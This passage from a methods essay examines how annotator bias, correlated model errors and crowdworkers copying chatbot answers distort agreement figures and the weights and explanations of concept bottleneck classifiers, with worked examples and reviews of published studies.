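| Dialect, hostile | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Dialect, harmless | 140 | 14 | 70 |
| Other, hostile | 240 | 216 | 240 |
| Other, harmless | 560 | 56 | 0 |
| **All hostile posts** | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| **All harmless posts** | 700 | 70 | 70 |

Kappa depends only on the last two rows, which are identical for A and B, so both annotators have a kappa of 0.77 with the correct labels. When kappa is calculated separately for each group of posts, A's is 0.77 for both groups, while B's is 0 for the dialect posts and 1 for the others. B calls half of the harmless dialect posts hostile, while A does so for only a tenth.

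A majority vote reduces errors like annotator A's but not errors like annotator B's. If five annotators like A err independently, their majority is wrong on fewer than one post in a hundred. The majority of five annotators like B is still wrong on half of the dialect posts.

### How much evidence a model needs

Annotators differ in how much evidence they need before they say that a concept is present. It is unclear how much GPT-3.5 needs. Lam and colleagues say it was more likely than people to mark a match, especially in borderline cases, but their figures for all four datasets conflict with this.

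Based on the averages that Lam and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 marked about 56 political posts for every 100 that the person marked. It marked about 82 per 100 for both research abstracts and statements about the impact of AI research, and about 88 per 100 for toxic comments. These ratios are calculated as F1/(2P − F1), where P is the precision, and are rough because precision varied widely between concepts. They probably also understate the gap, because Lam and colleagues drew up to half of each sample from texts that GPT-3.5 had already matched, which left fewer of its misses to find.

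Both descriptions could be true if the model tended to count borderline texts as matches but missed matches that required background knowledge. The researchers' cut-off also affected the number of matches, which would have been higher if they had counted "agree" as well as "strongly agree".

Imamovic and colleagues mention a similar pattern in a 2024 study of evaluative language, where ChatGPT was usually right about the expressions it picked out but missed several others. Newer models may well have different thresholds.

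Models may also tend to give a definite answer when the text doesn't settle the question, as GPT-4 did in 2023 with "Fact Checking", but good measurements of this bias in recent models are hard to find. However, GPT-4 answered "unknown" about Wi-Fi for almost every restaurant review. Perhaps models can more easily detect that a text doesn't mention a topic than that it mentions the topic without enough evidence for an answer.

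The other is the halo effect, in which the overall tone of a text colours the label for a single concept. People probably show it too, which would explain why most of the crowdworkers called the ambiance at Shorebreak negative, though the reviewer might have hated the food. CEBaB's rewritten reviews would allow a direct test. If a rewrite changes only the food from good to bad and the model's label for service gets worse, the change in food has influenced the service label.

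### Beliefs and toxicity labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines how annotators' identities and beliefs affect their judgements of offensive language. For the study, 641 American crowdworkers filled in questionnaires about their attitudes and rated the same 15 posts: five with racist content about Black people, five in African American English and five with swearwords. The table gives the correlation between each attitude and the ratings, with a dash where the paper reports no significant link.

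| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | Dialect posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Conservative annotators were more lenient than liberal ones about the racist posts, but stricter about swearing and slightly stricter about the dialect. Adjusting each person's ratings for general strictness would not remove this bias, because its direction depends on the text.

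The effects also differ greatly in size. Annotators' racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in their ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were (0.57² ≈ 0.32), but less than 1 per cent for the dialect posts. Sap and colleagues describe their associations as strong, which is fair only for the anti-Black posts. Annotators' race mattered less than they expected. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 out of 5 against 3.59), and the two groups didn't differ significantly on the dialect posts.

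In a second study, closer to ordinary dataset work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservatives again rated dialect posts as more offensive and more racist, although some of these posts also contained vulgar language.

The participants gave their own opinions instead of applying a codebook, so some of the variation is honest disagreement that clear rules might have reduced. Rules don't seem to remove it completely, since Sap and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found bias against African American English even in datasets whose annotators had followed detailed definitions. A majority vote doesn't remove it either, because the result depends on who is in the majority. Of the 641 crowdworkers, 59 per cent were liberal and 29 per cent conservative.

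Sap and colleagues then tested whether an automatic system resembled some annotators more than others. They used Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier. It is older than current language models and doesn't follow written instructions. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. This difference was just short of statistically significant. For dialect posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of women than of men (a difference of 0.22), and closer to those of people who believe there is one correct way to use English (0.14).

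Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study, and its results may not hold for current language models. But the results do show that a classifier can match one group better than another, which a single agreement figure for everyone would not show.

### Mistakes that models share

Agreement between two models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. On another set, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly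 stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors make better models less useful for checking one another, but some of this overlap may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Some of the "correct" answers may also be wrong, in which case good models would be marked wrong on the same questions despite answering correctly.

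Kim and colleagues' third test was closer to concept labelling. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same pairs by hand. Each model's error was its rating minus the human rating. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

That figure is probably too high, because both models' errors are calculated against the same human rating. If the person rates a résumé too low, both models appear to rate it too high. Even if the person and the two models all made independent errors of the same typical size, the calculated errors of the two models would have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, but the correlation can't separate errors that the models share from the person's errors.

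Their main measure wouldn't work for yes-or-no concepts, since two wrong answers are always the same. A useful measure for these concepts is how often models are wrong on the same texts. If three models are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent of texts when their errors are independent, but on 10 per cent, the same as one model alone, when they err on exactly the same texts.

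Some studies of concept labels also point to shared errors. In the TED talks, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, which come from different companies, all found most of the Affect but missed most of the Judgement. A majority vote among them would have kept this mistake and still looked trustworthy, because the models would often have agreed.

### Inattention and misunderstanding

Careless human labelling can produce random errors or biases. Someone who clicks at random lowers agreement with everyone. Someone who always chooses the most common label gets every text with a less common label wrong. Tired annotators make more mistakes late in a session, and if everyone reads the texts in the same order, these mistakes fall on the same texts. Giving each person a different random order spreads the mistakes out.

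Misunderstanding the instructions can bias even a careful annotator's labels, as it did for the two German students who marked unmentioned concepts as neutral. Donhauser and colleagues kept these labels in the data because they considered the mistake common and instructive. The majority vote could correct it only because the two students worked on different batches. If they had shared a batch of three annotators, they would have outvoted the student who had understood.

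The 24 linguistics students who labelled the English TED talks were not native speakers, and Imamovic and colleagues suspect that this affected the students' agreement.

### Crowdworkers who ask a language model

Human labels are useful for checking a model only if people produced them. Crowdworkers are usually paid by the task, so they have a reason to hand the work to a chatbot. Researchers have used very different methods to estimate how often this happens.

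For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT, and checked its results against records of what the workers had typed and pasted. The next month, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for pasted text and other signs of chatbot use in a short survey about drones with some open-ended questions.

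*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has much more direct evidence. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to the times of 712,930 pieces of work.

| Study | Platform and date | Work | Estimated share done with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | 46 summaries | 33% to 46% |
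| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | 168 summaries | 33% to 35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey | Under 10% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, summer 2025 | Survey | Over 80% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Studies of all kinds | 1.0% |

The 2023 summaries are a poor guide to concept labels, because summarising a medical abstract is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot, whereas choosing "positive", "negative" or "unknown" takes one click. The 1 per cent estimate is more relevant because it covers ordinary research tasks. It may be too high, because it includes only frequent ChatGPT users, or too low, because it leaves out other chatbots, which 76.5 per cent of the people who shared their histories used more than once a month.

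Workers also use ChatGPT for labelling tasks. Among the submissions where workers had used it, 53 per cent included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, and a label such as "negative" looks the same whether the worker chose it or copied it from ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help, including all 60 decided cases where the instructions clearly forbade it.

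The problem looks much worse on MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a comparison of platforms in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16 per cent of MTurk responses. Xu and Malkin's figure is far higher, partly because they counted anyone who seemed to have had help with even one open-ended answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 reported seeing workers use chatbots, and six of the 44 had kept the affected answers without any special treatment.

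A low average rate of chatbot use can still affect a small dataset, because the use is concentrated among a few workers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Donhauser and colleagues hired 30 crowdworkers on Prolific to label 200 sentences each. If each worker had an independent 1 per cent chance of using a chatbot, the chance that at least one did would be 26 per cent. That worker would have cast one of the three votes on each of those 200 sentences.

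### How copied labels inflate agreement

When researchers compare a model with people who copied some of their answers from a similar model, they partly compare the model with itself. Let a be the model's agreement with genuine human labels, m its agreement with the chatbot that people copied from, and c the share of human labels that are copied. If copying is equally likely on every text, the measured agreement is

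(1 − c)·a + c·m.

Agreement between people also rises, but by less, because it increases to m only when both people copy. The table is based on assumed match rates of 70 per cent between two people's genuine labels, 70 per cent between a genuine label and a model's label, and 95 per cent between two models' labels.

| Share of human labels copied | Model and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
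| None | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 72.3% |
| 80% | 90.0% | 86.0% |

The effect is negligible at 1 per cent, but at 30 per cent the model seems to agree with people clearly better than they agree with one another, even though it is no better than another person. Human-human agreement is usually the best benchmark, but comparing a model with it does not guard against this effect.

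The same thing can happen when researchers openly show annotators a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and changed how often they chose each label. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Some suggestions may have corrected mistakes, but on questions with several reasonable answers, much of the rise could come from annotators accepting the model's choice.

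Comparing workers' labels with one another doesn't reliably expose those who copy from language models, because workers who copy from similar models agree with one another. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, showed this using 3,459 social media comments that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. They replaced some workers' labels with GPT-4's and other workers' labels with random or nearly constant answers, and scored every worker by agreement with the rest. A genuine worker outscored a simulated cheat only 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

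Their own method raised this to 91 per cent. The researcher has a language model label the texts, then measures how well workers agree on texts that the model gave the same label. Within each of these groups, workers who copied from a model show little further agreement, while people who read the texts still tend to notice the same things. The method works best when the researcher uses the same model as the cheats, and all the cheats in this test were simulated.

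The results also suggest that people share something the models' labels don't capture. It could be a better understanding of the comments or a common prejudice, and agreement alone doesn't show which.

### Which side is wrong?

The 1,000 posts from the start of this section show why. Suppose a biased annotator finds all 300 hostile posts but also calls 70 harmless dialect posts hostile, and an unbiased annotator makes no mistakes.

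| Person | Model | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 100% | 1.00 |
| Biased | Biased in the same way | 100% | 1.00 |
| Biased | Unbiased | 93% | 0.84 |
| Unbiased | Biased | 93% | 0.84 |

A person and a model can agree perfectly when they share a bias against a dialect, but agreement falls when only one of them has it. A kappa of 0.84 doesn't show which one is biased. If it is the person, adjusting the prompt until the model matches the human labels would raise kappa to 1 but make the model worse.

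Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers to mark other models. The marks were too high for models less accurate than the marker, because they made some of the same mistakes as the marker. The marks were too low for more accurate models, because those models lost marks when they correctly answered questions that the marker got wrong. Human reference labels can penalise a better annotator in the same way.

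The choice of annotators can also change how closely a model agrees with people, even if the model's labels stay the same. If a research team recruited more people who scored high on racist beliefs, Perspective's agreement with the team's labels for anti-Black posts would probably rise.

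## How do labelling errors change the classifier?

A wrong concept label on a new text produces one wrong score and perhaps one wrong prediction. Wrong labels in the training data change the weights of the prediction layer, which apply to every text the classifier processes. These errors are harder to notice, because a distorted weight looks like a finding about what matters to people.

### One concept with random errors

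Suppose the food is good in half of reviews and bad in the other half, and nothing else affects the rating. Good food earns four stars and bad food two. If good food is scored +1, bad food is scored −1 and the starting value is 3, the correct weight for food is 1.

Now an annotator mislabels 10 per cent of the reviews at random. Nine in ten of the reviews labelled "good" really have four stars and the tenth has two, so their average is 3.8. The reviews labelled "bad" average 2.2. The weight that fits these labels best is 0.8. In general, if the true weight is β and the error rate is e, the fitted weight is

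(1 − e)·β + e·(−β) = (1 − 2e)·β.

An error rate e of 10 per cent therefore reduces the weight by 20 per cent, and an error rate of 25 per cent halves it. For a balanced concept, 1 − 2e is also the annotator's kappa with the correct labels. At a kappa of 0.8, which many researchers would call strong, the weight still shrinks by a fifth.

Labelling errors shrink the weights of rare concepts much more than those of common ones. If 5 per cent of texts contain a concept, and the annotator mislabels 10 per cent of the texts that contain it and 10 per cent of those that don't, only 32 per cent of the texts labelled "yes" contain the concept, along with 0.6 per cent of those labelled "no". The concept's weight is multiplied by the difference between these two shares, so it keeps less than a third of its true size.

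The prediction layer is still working correctly. If an annotator is wrong one time in ten, 3.8 stars is the best guess for a review they label "good". The weight of 0.8 accurately reflects how ratings vary with the annotator's labels, but understates how they vary with the actual quality of the food. The shrinkage can be milder in a system such as C3M, where a smaller model learns from thousands of labels and can average out some of the random errors before its scores reach the prediction layer.

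### A second concept takes the credit

Shrinkage alone would be fairly harmless, since the explanation would still name the right concept. With two related concepts, random errors do something worse.

Keep the food as the only thing that affects the stars, and add a score for service. Service is also good in half of the reviews, and it matches the food in 80 per cent of them, which gives the two a correlation of 0.6. The annotator labels service perfectly and mislabels the food 10 per cent of the time. The errors reduce the food label's correlation with the stars to 0.8 and its correlation with service to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Service still has a correlation of 0.6 with the stars. The least-squares weights then have to satisfy

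w(food) + 0.48·w(service) = 0.8

0.48·w(food) + w(service) = 0.6

and the solution is about 0.67 for food and 0.28 for service. Without the errors, it would be 1 and 0.

The classifier gives weight to service because service quality helps to detect the annotator's mistakes. When the food is labelled "good", it is actually good 97 per cent of the time if the service is also good, but 69 per cent of the time if the service is bad. The distorted weights therefore predict better from the faulty labels than the true weights of 1 and 0 do, with a mean squared error of 0.30 rather than 0.40. More training data won't remove the distortion, because the two equations don't depend on the number of reviews.

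The explanations are now wrong, and a reader can't tell. For a review with good food and a rude waiter, the classifier predicts 3 + 0.67 − 0.28 = 3.39 stars. The explanation attributes the 0.28-star deduction to the waiter, although no reviewer took off a star for service. Changing the service score from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 0.56 stars, when it should have no effect.

Food and service probably tend to be good or bad together in ordinary reviews. The rewritten reviews in CEBaB change one aspect at a time, which should weaken such correlations, so experiments on CEBaB may understate this problem.

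### Errors with a pattern

Labelling errors can make an effect look larger as well as smaller, although many researchers believe they can only make it look smaller. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that this belief holds for random errors in a linear regression with a single predictor. With several predictors, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can push a coefficient away from zero, and systematic errors can push it in either direction.

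Labelling errors can flip the sign of a concept's weight. Suppose that half of all restaurants are quiet, that quietness lowers the rating slightly, with a true weight of −0.1, and that everything else about the visit adds or subtracts one star. In one review out of five, the annotator ignores the evidence about noise and labels the restaurant quiet if the review's overall tone is positive and not quiet if it is negative. These labels are right half the time by chance, so 90 per cent of all labels are accurate. If the classifier has no other concept that captures the tone, the fitted weight is 0.8·(−0.1) + 0.2·(1) = +0.12, which wrongly implies that quietness raises the rating.

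TeBlunthuis and colleagues found distortions like these in real data. They took 448,000 news-site comments that people had labelled for toxicity and labelled them again with Perspective, the commercial classifier. Perspective was 92 per cent accurate, but it labelled comments toxic too often when the writer mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. When they used toxicity to help predict which comments disclosed an identity, the human labels revealed a direct link between disclosure and the number of likes, but Perspective's labels didn't. Errors in the toxicity labels had changed the result for likes, as in the example with the waiter. When they predicted toxicity itself, Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of likes that didn't appear with the human labels.

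Studies of language models report the same problem. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that labels can bias a regression even when they are more than 90 per cent accurate. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), prestige cues and the surrounding context shift models' labels by amounts far too large and regular to be random noise. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), regressions on uncorrected model labels had a 30 to 38 per cent risk of reporting an effect that did not exist, when the intended risk was 5 per cent. Simply pooling the model's labels with a human-labelled sample did not solve this, but one statistical correction brought the risk back to 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels.

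These studies are about regressions in social science, where the coefficient is the result. But a classifier's prediction layer is the same kind of equation, and its coefficients are used to explain the classifier's predictions.

### Adding GPT-4's labels to human ones

C3M is the best-known experiment on how labelling errors change a text classifier. Tan and colleagues trained their smaller models in three ways: on human concept labels only, on human and GPT-4 labels treated alike, and on both sets of labels with the mixing method, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples. The table shows how often each model predicted the concept labels correctly for restaurant reviews.

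| Smaller model | Human labels only | GPT-4's labels added | GPT-4's labels added, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 86.5% | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| BERT | 93.7% | 89.6% | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa | 96.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that uncritical use of noisy labels misleads the classifier and that mixing corrects this. But the test set appears to have changed between the first column and the other two. They describe the later results as coming from the enlarged dataset, whose test portion has ten concepts instead of four and 500 extra Yelp reviews. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the six new concepts and for all the Yelp reviews. If they used the whole test portion, people supplied only about 31 per cent of its concept labels.

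The new test is also easier in one respect, because "unknown" is the right answer about 79 per cent of the time on average for the six added concepts. Someone who always gave the most common label for each concept would be right about 58 per cent of the time on the original four concepts and 73 per cent on all ten.

RoBERTa's 96.3 per cent mostly shows that it learned to predict GPT-4's answers, which matched the human labels for restaurants only 69 to 79 per cent of the time. The figure therefore can't show that RoBERTa's concept scores match human judgement as well as they did before. The problem is much worse for films, where concept accuracy rose from 86.7 to 96.4 per cent but people had labelled only four of the eight concepts in 50 of the 1,050 test reviews, or about 2 per cent of the labels. Scoring RoBERTa on the four human-labelled concepts in the 1,685 original restaurant test reviews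 would show whether it still matches human judgement as well as before.

The second and third columns do share a test, so the benefit of mixing is real, at least for predicting this blend of labels. It is less certain that the benefit comes from coping with GPT-4's mistakes, because averaging pairs of examples is often used to improve neural networks and the paper reports no run that mixes human labels alone.

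The star ratings offer a fairer comparison, because the reviewers' ratings don't depend on GPT-4 and the paper reports how well an ordinary RoBERTa predicts them without concepts. With human labels only, the concept classifier was 0.4 percentage points behind the ordinary one. With GPT-4's labels added uncritically, it was 3.3 points behind, and with mixing it was 0.2 points behind. BERT and GPT-2 followed the same pattern. These results support the paper's main claim about predictions, but not its claim about the quality of the concepts.

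### How predictions survive bad labels

In the formula for one concept, if an annotator gets every label wrong, e is 1 and the weight becomes −β. The classifier learns to reverse the labels, so its task accuracy (the share of final labels it gets right) is as high as if every concept label had been right, even though agreement with people is zero.

Training fits the prediction layer's weights only to the final label, so the layer adapts to any labelling error the annotator makes consistently. Only inconsistent errors lower its accuracy, and related concepts can make up for some of that loss.

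In experiments on image classifiers, random labelling errors reduced accuracy more than consistent ones. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the standard set of bird photographs, which has 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts. With the original labels, their classifier named the right species 74.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 57.7 per cent when they flipped 10 per cent of the concept labels at random, and to 4.0 per cent when they flipped 40 per cent. With ChatGPT's labels instead of the originals, accuracy was still 68.5 per cent, although the paper reports that ChatGPT's labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8 per cent of the time.

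That agreement figure can't be raw agreement, because reversing all of ChatGPT's answers would then have made it 78 per cent accurate. It may count only the concepts that at least one side marked as present. The human labels are also far from perfect. De Santis, Tong and colleagues, discussed below, point out that a single non-expert crowdworker judged each attribute, and that some attributes, such as a red belly and a rufous one, are hard to tell apart. Still, ChatGPT's labels evidently differed a great deal from the human ones, and using them lowered the classifier's score by only 5.8 points.

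The likely reason is that ChatGPT labelled each species rather than each photograph. Every picture of a Le Conte's sparrow got the same set of answers. Even if many of those answers were wrong, the prediction layer could learn to associate the set with the species.

The way a classifier is trained matters too. If the concept scores and the final label are trained separately, random errors ruin the predictions first. If they are trained together, as in C3M, the scores can drift towards whatever predicts the final label. Park and colleagues' results for 40 per cent random errors show the trade:

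| Image task and training | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, separate | 85.4% | 4.0% |
| Birds, together | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| Animals, separate | 75.3% | 41.9% |
| Animals, together | 57.4% | 81.7% |

In the last row, the classifier identifies most of the animals, but its concept predictions are only slightly better than chance. A developer judging only by task accuracy would choose the version with the worse concepts both times.

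Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared expert labels with those of vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. They used three image tasks: finding a red pill shape among computer-drawn objects, predicting the recorded gender of a celebrity from a photograph, and identifying birds. Besides task performance, they measured four properties of the concept scores. The table below covers three of them and leaves out a score for unwanted correlations between concepts. Concept accuracy, here a statistic called AUC, is how reliably pictures with a concept score higher than pictures without it. Leakage is how much better the scores predict the final label than the true concepts could, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disentanglement is 1 if each score reflects a single concept and 0 if it reflects all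 of them equally. (Low disentanglement means entangled concepts, such as a score for a fringe that also tracks hair colour.)

The table compares the expert-labelled classifier with the model-labelled classifier that had the best task score. The model-labelled one used CLIP, a model that rates how well a description fits a picture.

| Image task | Labels | Task F1 | Concept accuracy (AUC) | Leakage | Disentanglement |
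|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn objects | Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Drawn objects | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Celebrities | Expert | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Celebrities | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Birds | Expert | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The predictions are about equally good on all three tasks, but the concepts are far worse with CLIP. On the celebrity task, the classifier with the worse concepts predicts better. The concept scores for CLIP are hard to take literally, because guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and averages this far below that are implausible. Their ranking is safer to rely on than their values. Leakage doesn't follow annotation quality neatly either. The expert-labelled classifier leaked a good deal on the celebrity task, and it leaked more than the CLIP classifier on the bird task.

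De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. (This is a different De Santis from the one who tested Mixtral on text.) They studied an image method that searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for its species, and replaced all the concept names with nonsense such as "bird pizza". In the examples they show, the classifier still named the right species from one or two concepts, because it could tell the species from which list a concept came from.

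### What carries over to text

The arithmetic at the start of this section applies to any concept scores, whether they come from pictures or sentences, and so does the reason consistent errors do little harm to predictions. The leak behind "bird pizza" also has a close counterpart in text, where the method of Sun, Oikarinen and Weng sets a concept's score to zero during training if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a different class.

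The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to text classifiers. A bird classifier has to choose among 200 species, many of which differ in only a few features, so a handful of wrong concepts can lead it to the wrong species. A restaurant review classifier chooses among five ordered ratings. The vision-language models that Debole and colleagues tested were also small, and the drawn objects were unlike anything in their training, whereas deciding if a review praises the food is close to what language models do best. Park and colleagues expect their main findings to hold for classifiers built on language models, because the two-stage design is the same, but they didn't test any and note the lack of suitable datasets.

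### Correcting the scores afterwards

Tan and colleagues used the enlarged restaurant dataset to test whether a user could repair individual predictions by correcting the concept scores after training had gone wrong. Replacing wrong scores with correct ones improved the star predictions substantially, and correcting more concepts improved them further. Random replacements made the predictions worse, but mixing reduced the harm, and two wrong replacements did very little.

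Here too, "correct" mostly means "what GPT-4 answered". In one example, the classifier gave a Las Vegas bakery five stars instead of four because it had missed what the review implied about the waiting time and the waiting area. Using GPT-4's labels for both concepts corrected the rating. A person then decided that GPT-4 was wrong about the waiting area, which the review didn't really discuss, and changed that label to "unknown". The rating stayed at four stars, so checking it could not have revealed GPT-4's mistake.

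Some of the replacement values also probably didn't match what the user meant. C3M's scores aren't limited to −1, 0 and +1, so Tan and colleagues entered the 5th percentile of a concept's training scores for "negative", the 50th for "unknown" and the 95th for "positive". But fewer than 5 per cent of reviews are negative about cleanliness, location, menu variety or the waiting area. If the scores run in order from negative to positive, the 5th percentile for these concepts is typical of a review that never mentions them, and the 50th percentile for food, which most reviews praise, is typical of a mildly positive review.

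Correcting concepts also can't repair the classifier's weights. In Park and colleagues' bird classifier, correcting every concept raised accuracy to 99.8 per cent after training on the original labels, but only to 53.1 per cent after training with 40 per cent random errors. At that error rate, several informative concepts had lost their influence for one sparrow species and irrelevant ones had gained it, as service did in the restaurant example. At a lower error rate of 20 per cent, correcting the five concepts the classifier was least certain about still raised accuracy from 50 to 71 per cent, while correcting five random ones raised it to 56 per cent. Li and Huai use uncertainty earlier, by estimating how reliable each language-model label is and accounting for this during training.

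Correcting a classifier's concepts to their true values can make it less accurate. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built an artificial image task with two types of robot that differ in their body parts, so the right answer for every concept was known. When they corrected all the concepts, accuracy rose from 77.6 to 85.7 per cent for a classifier trained on concept labels chosen to resemble a human annotator's list. For one trained on CLIP's labels for the same concepts, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent, little better than chance.

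To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the classifier's own yes-or-no answer. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The prediction layer had been relying on the exact scores. The difference between 0.7 and 0.9, for instance, carried information about the type of robot that was unrelated to the named part, and any correction removed that information. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

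The researchers also compared two sources of corrections that were each right about 80 per cent of the time. A simulated expert, equally reliable on every concept, achieved 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have made. A language model achieved 11 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the gains swapped too.

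## Does high agreement make an explanation faithful?

Suppose a classifier's explanation for a prediction is "This review got two stars because the service was poor." For this to be true, the service score must measure service, and it must have affected the prediction. The score also must not have carried any other information about the review, such as a complaint about the wine list, into the prediction. A classifier can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

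### What the prediction layer settles

When the prediction layer is linear, we can calculate whether a concept's score changed the prediction. Suppose a review complains only about the food and the service. With the invented weights from the lobster example, its predicted rating is 3 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.6, which rounds to two stars. With a service score of +1, the rating would be 2.6, or three stars. With a service score of 0, it would be 2.1, still two stars. So poor service explains the rating when compared with good service, but not when compared with no mention of service.

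The sum is complete only if the prediction layer receives nothing but the concept scores. Concept embedding models, a variant for images, also give the layer a list of unnamed numbers for each concept. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that such a classifier named the right bird species 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for a linear layer given only its concept scores. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) train a text classifier with an extra channel that lets uninterpretable information bypass the concepts. They add concepts until the classifier does about as well without the channel, then remove it, which makes the sum complete again.

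In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a text-generating model that uses the same kind of arithmetic, so the contributions of its concepts to each output add up exactly. They still measure separately how accurately the model predicts the concepts and how much of each prediction goes through those concepts rather than an unnamed remainder.

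Agreement with people and faithfulness should be kept separate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has tested it. The arithmetic of a linear layer is trivial to test, but it would be just as correct if the "service" score counted commas. Whether the score measures service depends on the annotator, and comparing the annotator's labels with people's helps check this.

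### The case for relying on agreement

In a Text Bottleneck Model, the service score can only be −1, 0 or +1, and the prediction layer receives nothing else about the service. Suppose GPT-4's service label matches people's on every review the classifier will ever process. Then replacing GPT-4 with people wouldn't change any scores, weights, predictions or explanations, so it wouldn't matter how GPT-4 arrived at its labels. Crowdworkers' labels are used without asking how they chose them, and it seems unfair to require more of a language model.

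The argument also allows for some disagreement between GPT-4 and people. If they agree on 95 per cent of reviews, the service part of the explanation uses the label a person would have chosen for 95 per cent of them.

This argument holds only if the labels match on every text, but studies measure agreement on a sample, often only a few hundred texts. Concepts also tend to occur together in ordinary samples. Saying that the classifier made its prediction because the waiter was rude also implies that it would have predicted something else if the waiter had been polite. A correct label doesn't establish this, and there is no review of the same evening with a polite waiter to test it on.

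### An annotator that reads only the tone

Suppose 1,000 restaurant reviews are split evenly between good and bad service, and also between positive and negative overall tone. Service and tone match in 900 of them. The other 100 are split evenly between positive reviews with bad service and negative reviews with good service.

One annotator ignores what the review says about the service and labels the service by the tone of the whole review. Another reads what the review says about the service but makes random mistakes in one review out of ten. The table shows how many of each annotator's labels match the correct human labels.

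| Reviews | Number | Tone annotator matches | Careless annotator matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and tone match | 900 | 900 | 810 |
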